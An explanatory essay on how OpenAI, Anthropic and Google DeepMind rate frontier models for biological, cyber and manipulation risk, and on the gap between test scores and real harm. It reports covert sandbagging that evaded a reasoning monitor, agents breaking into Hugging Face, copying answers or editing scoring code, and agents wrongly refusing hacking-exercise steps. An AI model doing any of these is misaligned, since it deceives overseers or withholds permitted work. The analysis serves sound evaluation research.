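# What AI companies' risk ratings for persuasion, cyberattack and biological threats say about real-world harm

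## What companies rate and what the ratings mean

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for a few abilities that could contribute to deaths or economic damage on a very large scale. They publish the results, often with a one-word rating for each area of danger. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it was the first model the company had placed at that level.

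OpenAI's "Critical" rating describes what Astra could do with the right tools and nothing standing in the way. It doesn't measure how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would get past the company's defences, or what damage they would do. The rating doesn't mean that OpenAI expected a catastrophe, so it is consistent with the decision to release the model.

OpenAI rates its models under a safety framework, a published document that lists the areas of danger the company watches and what it must do when a model becomes too capable in one of them. The framework sets capability thresholds for each area, which are written descriptions of the ability that triggers a rating. Astra was rated under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a beta that OpenAI (2023) issued in December 2023. OpenAI reports the test results and ratings for a particular model in a system card,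 which it publishes with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the day of the release. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls that limit users' access to a model's abilities.

### Score, capability, uplift, risk and harm

Suppose a hardware chain starts selling a gadget that opens locks. On the maker's test bench, it opens 18 of 20 locks, which is its score. Its capability is whether it can open ordinary front doors, with their worn locks. The score is evidence of that capability but doesn't prove it.

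Uplift is the difference the gadget makes to a particular person, compared with whatever else they could have used. A burglar who would otherwise break a window gains very little, while one who needs to leave no trace might gain a lot. Risk also depends on circumstances such as how many burglars there are, how many would buy the gadget, how many houses have alarms, and how much there is to steal. Harm is the burglaries that have actually happened. If the chain decides to sell only to registered locksmiths, that rule is a safeguard, which lowers the risk without changing the gadget's capability.

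A rating such as High or Critical is mostly a claim about a model's capability, and sometimes about uplift. Companies base it on scores and expert judgement. It does not measure risk, much less harm, though the names of the levels make this easy to forget.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

The Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. An ability reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it could open a new route with no ready precedent.

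OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It deliberately set this threshold very high, noting that its other safety work also covers lesser harms. The ratings therefore exclude much of what most people would call serious harm, such as a fraud that empties a few hundred pensioners' accounts or a ransomware attack that closes one hospital for a week.

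In biology, a model reaches High when its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let novices make biological or chemical weapons of a kind that already exists. OpenAI counts anyone with some basic technical training in a relevant field as a novice. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done otherwise, so this is a threshold for uplift. OpenAI sets the baseline as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is sensible for tracking how much AI has changed since then, but less helpful for judging what one new model adds. Someone who can't get help from that model in 2026 can try other models, and has better search engines than in 2021. The model's assistance could therefore be large compared with the 2021 baseline but small compared with the best alternative now available.

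A model is rated Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. It is also rated Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

A model reaches the High threshold for cyber risk when it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. Hardened targets are computer systems with modern security protections switched on and up to date. A model reaches Critical if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical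 systems with no human involved. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The definition of Critical in cyber describes what a model can do alone. It does not mention novices or include a baseline of other tools. Astra's rating by itself therefore contains no estimate of how much better a criminal gang would do with Astra than with the tools it already has. For the same reason, a High in biology and a High in cyber are not on a common scale, and I would not use them to argue that a model is equally dangerous in both.

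A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, shows the gap between ability and harm fairly clearly. OpenAI (2026) announced it on May 28 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its levels have numbers instead of names, but the top tiers for cyber and biology repeat the two Critical definitions almost word for word. Yet it sets the bar for harm at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and that dollar figure differs from the one in the first document by a factor of at least 100. If OpenAI had derived the capability thresholds from an amount of expected damage, changing the amount that much should have changed the thresholds too.

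The same document names harmful manipulation as a risk, including influence operations and election interference, but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. The Preparedness Framework doesn't track persuasion either. OpenAI dropped it from the tracked areas in April 2025, as *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports. OpenAI therefore publishes no persuasion rating, which doesn't mean that it has rated the risk as low.

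### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. CB-2 is for help with novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes. CB-1 is fairly close to OpenAI's High, and CB-2 to the part of OpenAI's Critical that concerns new threats, though the two companies' definitions refer to slightly different users.

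The companies treat cyber risk differently. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, had no formal cyber threshold, so it has no equivalent to Astra's "Critical" rating. This does not mean that Claude models are weaker at hacking. Anthropic does test its models for cyber ability and reports the scores in its system cards.

Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level" for an ability level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. It calls every such level "critical", whereas OpenAI uses the word only for the higher of its two thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has levels for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack, and it added one for harmful manipulation. That level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially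 change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Unlike OpenAI's cyber definitions, this threshold includes expected harm, which makes it more relevant to risk and presumably harder to test.

### The ratings and their dates

The table lists OpenAI's ratings with their dates. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it lists the thresholds they rate against and the areas where they have no thresholds.

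| Company | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Persuasion and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: ChatGPT agent (July 17, 2025); GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026) | First High: GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026). First Critical: GPT-6 Astra (September 1, 2026). Critical: GPT-6 Cyber (November 5, 2026) | Not rated since April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 | No formal threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0, February 2026) | No formal threshold in the same policy |
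| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level (framework of September 2025) | Critical capability level (same framework) | Critical capability level for harmful manipulation (same framework) |

Astra also has a rating in OpenAI's remaining area: OpenAI placed it below High for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's High ratings do not all rest on equally strong evidence. A High can mean that a model has the rated capability, or that OpenAI could not show that it doesn't. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that OpenAI "decided to treat" the launch as High in biology. More than a year later, OpenAI still described Astra's High in biology as a precaution, and added that further laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

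OpenAI strengthened its claim about Astra's cyber capabilities within a month. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By September 1, after more benchmarks and expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system, it said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

The definitions may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training as well as release. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, a stronger word than OpenAI used. At the end of September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wants before large training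 runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

I can find no published revision of the 2025 text. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists none between October 7 and November 9. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published for a life-sciences model and dated October 30, still list the same three areas. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release, so the company's practice probably now goes beyond the 2025 text. That text is still the best guide to what "High" and "Critical" mean.

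### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first decides whether a model has reached a threshold. It then decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, taking into account how likely harm is in actual use. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and for a model rated Critical it must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

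According to OpenAI, Astra could lead to severe cyber harm if malicious people use it or if it takes unauthorised actions on its own. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, in which prompts try to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses automated classifiers and account-level restrictions. To guard against unauthorised actions, it added monitoring that can stop a task midway. It also initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Based on these safeguards, OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable.

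None of these measures changed the rating, because the threshold applies to the model's ability before safeguards. This is the main reason a high rating is not a forecast of harm. But if the safeguards fail, because someone finds a reliable jailbreak or steals the model, the rating fairly describes the ability that person can then use.

The judgement about safeguards is harder for an outsider to check than the rating. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not define that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. When the case arose, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work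 under stricter controls, and set out in *Path to Astra* what the safeguards had to achieve. This may well have been reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the requirements while a particular model was waiting for release, and then decided for itself that the model met them.

Models with the same rating can pose different risks, as GPT-6 Cyber and Astra do. Both are rated Critical. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit security flaws, and on November 5, 2026 it released the model to a small group of vetted customers, the broadcaster CNA reported. These customers are security professionals who need it for advanced offensive work, whereas Astra went to a broad public with instructions to refuse dangerous cyber requests. The two releases therefore differ in who is likely to misuse the model, what obstacles they would face and how likely the misuse is to be detected.

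## How test results become a rating

Astra's High rating in biology and chemistry is easier to trace than its Critical rating in cybersecurity, because OpenAI published the tests behind the High rating, along with the score it was looking for and the score Astra got on each. All of them are biology tests. OpenAI prioritizes biological threats because they could be more severe than chemical ones, and it bases the rating for both on the biology results.

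OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to novices, but OpenAI can't safely test that help by giving novices a pathogen to work with. It relies instead on a hypothesis that much of what holds novices back is the difficulty of laboratory work, especially working out why an experiment has failed. Biologists call this skill tacit knowledge because people mostly learn it at the bench rather than from papers. OpenAI therefore tests whether a model can troubleshoot experiments and compares its answers with those of working scientists.

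### The four tests for High

The virology test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. A group of 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. The 78th percentile of that group was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as its indicative threshold. This means a score that a company treats as a sign, though not proof, that a model has the ability described in its framework.

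ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. Each question contains a procedure with a glaring error added and a description of the failed result, and the model has to give the fix. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple choice, and OpenAI removed the options to make them harder and more realistic.

OpenAI wrote the tacit knowledge test with the firm Gryphon Scientific. It has 60 multiple-choice questions covering all five stages of making a biological threat, and only people who work in the field or have tried the procedure should know the answers. The threshold for this test is the score earned by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Pooled answers usually score higher than a typical member of the group, so this threshold is probably harder to beat than an average expert's score.

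For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each, with subtler errors than those in ProtocolQA. None of the material is online, so a model can't have memorised it.

| Test | Human comparison | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
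|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four tests on the adjusted scores, but only two on the raw ones. It passed the tacit knowledge test only on the adjusted score.

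### Counting refusals as right answers

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous biology questions, or to answer them only in part. Such responses earn nothing in the raw score, even if the model could have answered correctly. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also calculates a refusal-adjusted score that counts every refusal as a success. It calls the result a conservative upper bound on performance.

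On the tacit knowledge test, Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60. Its adjusted score is equivalent to 54, because it counts as correct the 16 questions that Astra declined to answer fully. The threshold was 48, or 80%, so Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right. If it had guessed among the four options, it would have got about 4 right and scored 70%. If it had done as well on them as on the 44 questions it did answer, it would have scored about 86% and passed. The pass is therefore plausible, but it depends on the assumption that Astra would have got enough of the declined questions right.

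When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra, it instead left refused questions out of the calculation. This in effect assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test by this method, which was still far above 31% and the highest score SecureBio had seen.

OpenAI's method gives a model a higher score the more it refuses, so a model that refused every question would get 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training, not greater ability. The adjusted scores are reasonable for deciding whether to take precautions, but poor for tracking how capability changes from one model to the next.

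### How much the passes are worth

The only test Astra failed uses glaring errors in published procedures, and it seems like it should be the easiest. Astra's raw score on it is only seven points below its score on TroubleshootingBench, which it passed. The outcomes differ mainly because the human scientists did much better on the published procedures, which made the threshold for that test almost 18 points higher.

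The choice of scientists therefore matters, and the groups are small. With 12 people, the 80th percentile falls around the third-best performer, and a different dozen could easily move it by several points. This hardly matters for TroubleshootingBench, because Astra beat the threshold by 12 points even before any adjustment. On ProtocolQA, Astra missed the threshold by about 9 points after adjustment, and it might have passed if the 19 scientists had been weaker.

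OpenAI also thinks that two of the three passed tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, meaning that strong models all score close to the highest score they can reach, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. That can happen at a score as low as 63% if some of the questions are ambiguous. Astra still passed both tests, but if they are saturated, they can't show whether it would be more useful to a novice than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is considering retiring both, which would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed.

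OpenAI publishes no formula for turning three passes out of four into a High rating. It weighs the scores along with red-teaming (testers' attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model), outside tests and earlier laboratory studies with people, and concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". There is good reason to apply the High safeguards even on uncertain evidence. If Astra can't really help novices, the safeguards will cost OpenAI some money and block some honest biologists' requests, which is much less serious than releasing a model that can help novices with weaker safeguards than it needs.

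### Why biology stopped short of Critical

A model can reach Critical by helping an expert develop a new threat. OpenAI believes that coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens are among the main obstacles, so it tests skills that biological designers need. The tests are proxies, which are harmless or nearly harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as designing a weapon.

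One test concerns AAV, a virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. The model receives 5,000 altered versions of the virus's protein shell, with laboratory measurements of how well each one packages DNA. It then ranks 1,100 more. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking, and a simple method based on a freely available protein model gets 0.288.

OpenAI introduced the other three tests with Astra, and all use unpublished experimental data, so the answers can't have been in the model's training material. In one, the model predicts how single changes to the human protein SHP2 affect its function, after seeing the results for about half of the 411 changes. In another, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying different mammals' versions of the receptor ACE2. The academics who did that experiment used stand-in viruses that couldn't reproduce. In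 the last, the model follows viruses that infect bacteria through 30 days of evolution and predicts which mutations will come next.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| SHP2 function (share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Coronavirus cell entry (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
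| Virus evolution (prediction error, lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

A helpful-only model is a version the company has not trained to refuse requests. OpenAI uses it here because the ordinary Astra often declines to help in the areas where Critical abilities lie. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, so refusals don't explain the low scores.

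OpenAI found these thresholds difficult to set and calls them preliminary. It based those for the three new tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a statistical baseline for virus evolution. For AAV, it used guidance from internal and external experts. Astra fell so far short on the new tests that moderately lower thresholds would not have changed the results. The AAV result is more sensitive to the choice of threshold, since both Astra and its predecessor would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5.

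OpenAI argues, most clearly about SHP2, that the task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited Critical abilities. This is a fair point, but a model might be mediocre at predicting measurements and still save an expert months of planning or reading. All four tests also concern design, and none measures whether a model could carry out the whole engineering process by itself, which is the other way to reach Critical.

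SecureBio's outside tests come a little closer to that, and Astra improved on them. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that generated designable proteins within the limits on time and computing. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, Astra's average was almost the same as its predecessor's, but one of its answers was the first to earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that answer's efficiency and reliability, and it remains uncertain whether it would work in practice.

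OpenAI seems to apply different standards of proof to the two levels. It rates Astra High because the evidence is worrying enough to justify precaution, but withholds Critical because no test result crossed the Critical threshold. If OpenAI held biology to the standard it used for cyber in August, when it could not rule out Critical, it would have to ask whether four preliminary proxies are enough to rule it out. They may be, since most of Astra's results fell well short of the thresholds, but that is harder to judge than whether Astra crossed one.

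### A clue in a variable name

OpenAI also reported the last results from two older Critical tests that it is retiring, and explained what was wrong with them. In the protein-binding test, the model received five candidate proteins, only one of which actually attached to the target. The test was meant to hide this from the model, but OpenAI found in the test transcripts that some interim versions had inferred it from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true".

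This clue makes the answer much easier to guess. If a model gets credit only for naming exactly the right set of binders, a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, because five candidates allow 31 possible sets. A model that knows there is exactly one binder can guess correctly 20% of the time without knowing any biology, and the threshold for this test was 30%. The final Astra scored 0%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6%, so the clue can't have inflated its result. A zero is still hard to interpret, since it could reflect how the model approached the task as much as its knowledge of proteins.

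The other retired test asked models to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins. A second AI model, BPNet, scored the designs, and they were not checked in a laboratory. OpenAI worried that a stronger model might learn to copy BPNet's mistakes and appear to improve at biology. Astra beat a standard design program in 11.27% of cases, against a threshold of 90%.

Both flaws concern construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. OpenAI found them by examining its own tests and, to its credit, published them. An outsider who had seen only the scores could not have spotted the variable name.

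### Upper bounds and lower bounds

OpenAI calls the refusal-adjusted scores an upper bound, but describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra could do. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". These statements are compatible. Counting refusals as successes gives the highest score Astra could have got on those questions in that set-up, and maximum effort gets the most out of the model as it stands. But someone with better prompts, better tools or the means to retrain the model might get more out of it than OpenAI did. Testers call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation", and no test can prove that they have done it fully.

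A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide the sandbagging, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

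Astra did this when instructed to, and OpenAI presents no evidence that Astra held back in the biology tests. Still, the result weakens conclusions that depend on low scores, including the decision not to rate Astra Critical. The High rating is less affected because it depends mostly on Astra doing well, which Astra can't fake by sandbagging.

### The same tests, a different rating

Companies can use similar tests and still reach ratings that mean different things. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small programming model that Meta released with open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. Meta's biology tests included SecureBio's virology test and a version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI compares its model with human experts, but Meta compared its own with three open models that people could already download. The new model did about as well or worse, and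 Meta concluded that releasing it would add little to the existing risk and rated the model "moderate".

Comparing a new model with the open models already in circulation comes closer to measuring what one more model adds than OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 does. But this baseline moves as open models improve. If they became dangerous, a new model of equal ability would still pass. OpenAI's threshold for a High rating doesn't move in this way. Astra did about as well as its predecessor on several biology tests and was also rated High.

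Meta also assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what happens when someone retrains the model to remove its refusals. This assumption is generous, since anyone can retrain the model. Meta acknowledges the gap and says it intends to explore such retraining in future. OpenAI's helpful-only tests at least partly cover this kind of retraining.

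### Companies marking their own work

OpenAI chose the biology tests, set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. Its Safety Advisory Group, leadership and board committee, which are also part of the company, sign off on the safeguards. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a release has a reason to prefer tests that give its model a lower rating. None of this shows that OpenAI got Astra's rating wrong, and rating it High went against the company's commercial interest.

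The wording of the frameworks leaves companies a lot of room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, after the study appeared, so its score applies to an older version. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

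OpenAI's framework defines "severe" harm by numbers of deaths and dollars, but it doesn't give a probability. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the greatest risk they will accept as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. Without a stated likelihood, outsiders can't tell whether safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk have reduced it to one in a thousand or one in ten. This also has legal consequences, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and a vague commitment is harder to break.

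Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that some discretion may be pragmatic when the technical facts are uncertain. They graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies more broadly, ranked Anthropic first overall but OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because of the breadth of OpenAI's tests. Even a company that tests its models more thoroughly than its rivals can leave itself free to decide how to interpret the results.

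Critics also object that companies revise the rules they are supposed to follow. Companies reply that they are still learning. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, developers may update their policies as they understand the risks better. The protein-binding test, for example, was a rule that needed changing. Stelling and colleagues don't dispute that some changes are improvements, but they argue that outsiders can't tell which ones are without a record of each change and the reasons for it. They also found commitments that had weakened with no clear justification.

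On the Critical tests, OpenAI largely met that standard. It explained why it was retiring the old tests, reported their results one last time, and said it had begun work on the replacements before it started testing Astra. But it published the new thresholds in the same document as Astra's scores, so readers can't check whether it set the thresholds before seeing the scores. OpenAI could easily avoid this problem with its next model by publishing the thresholds before testing begins.

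### What the outside assessors will check

OpenAI's main response to the criticism that it grades its own models is to bring in outside testers. OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments help validate its claims and protect against blind spots. SecureBio's work on Astra is one example, though OpenAI still decided what SecureBio's results meant for the rating.

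In September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access" after the company's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for such work, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI announced the first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

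Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

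None of these tasks involves checking the biology or cyber ratings. Nobody has asked the assessors whether 31% is the right threshold in virology, whether refusals should count as successes, or whether four proxies are enough to justify rating a model below Critical. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi objects more broadly that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still thinks the four assessors are good choices and the projects are worth doing.

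Most of the criticism has been about the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI in many cases approves members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. In response to the radio report, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

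The assessors did win some protection. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not to drop a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo's project is the most likely to affect the ratings, though indirectly. If its team finds that models can hide their reasoning from OpenAI's monitors without being told to, low scores on the Critical tests will be weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

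## The steps between a test score and real-world harm

Even if outside assessors checked every biology and cyber score that OpenAI published for Astra and found no mistakes, the scores wouldn't show that anyone will come to harm. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what they could have done without it, and how good their victims' defences are.

Take an invented case. A new model solves 80% of a set of hacking exercises, and a newspaper predicts that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, will do more damage. The prediction rests on five premises:

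1. The score measures the model's ability to hack.
2. That ability works outside the test, on real networks.
3. The model adds to what attackers could already do.
4. Attackers use this model and get past its safeguards.
5. Defences fail, and damage follows.

The newspaper's prediction depends on all five premises being true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Someone could find every premise plausible and still think the prediction is probably wrong.

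Researchers in psychology and education have long studied what a test score allows people to conclude. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this work to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. They argue that validity depends on the claim someone draws from a test, and that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. A model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably also solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but the same result is much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Predicting next year's ransomware losses from a set of cyberattack exercises goes even further beyond what was measured, so it needs stronger evidence still.

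### Whether the score measures the ability

A model can get the right answer without having the ability that the test is supposed to measure. This is a problem of construct validity, and the variable name in OpenAI's protein-binding test raised doubts about it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in code to retrieve hidden information. The model may remember the solution if the task was in its training data, or find one online if it can search the internet. Testers can cut off the internet, but then the test is less like a real attack, because real attackers are online.

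*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from several testing organisations in which agents found the answers to hacking exercises on blogs or changed the code that scored them. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

Testers can check a score against the agent's log, which records its commands, its errors and often its written reasoning. This lets them see whether the agent found the flaw or copied the answer. They can also use logs to spot scores that are too low. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that did unexpectedly badly on 40 professional-level hacking exercises, each attempted ten times. When the researchers read some of the logs, they found that the agent had sometimes declined key steps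 as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Anyone who had seen only the score would have put those failures down to a lack of skill. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of the refusals, because models refuse in many ways.

Kirgis and colleagues found a larger error in an airline customer-service test, in which an agent must follow company policy while talking to a simulated customer. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then reviewed the logs, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults, such as an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy. On average, the 13 models had solved 20.8% of the tasks five times out of five. Without the faulty tasks, the average was 40.0%.

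These figures imply that the agents reliably passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks, so almost all of that half of the test counted as failures. But the search for faults began with tasks that agents had failed, so it was better at finding faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. The true score could therefore be somewhat below 40%.

Logs can run to millions of words, so researchers use AI judges to read them, and the judges make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that it is easier to spot a particular behaviour in a log than to carry out the task, and that people can check a sample of the judges' decisions. That seems right for obvious cheating or refusals, but it is less reassuring if an agent's written reasoning leaves out its actual reasons. Outsiders can't check either kind of case unless the company shares its logs.

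### Studies of benchmarks

Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks that let people compare models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 articles about benchmarks for language models. Many of the articles used unclear or contested definitions of what they were measuring, and 27% chose at least some tasks for convenience.

Safety benchmarks have further problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. Without that distinction, a model that gives one rude answer and one recipe for poison could get the same score as a model that gives two rude answers. Some safety benchmarks are also too easy to show differences between models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026)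 found average pass rates between 92% and 94% on three sets of questions from the HELM Safety collection, with almost every model passing almost every question.

Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model behaves safely, for instance by refusing a dangerous request, while the tests behind a High or Critical rating mostly measure what a model can do. The capability tests may not share the benchmarks' faults, but those faults are a reason to ask for evidence that either kind of test is valid before relying on it.

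In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues looked for that evidence in *Safety, or Just Capability?* by running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. The researchers wanted to know whether a developer could use one of these scores as a general measure of safety.

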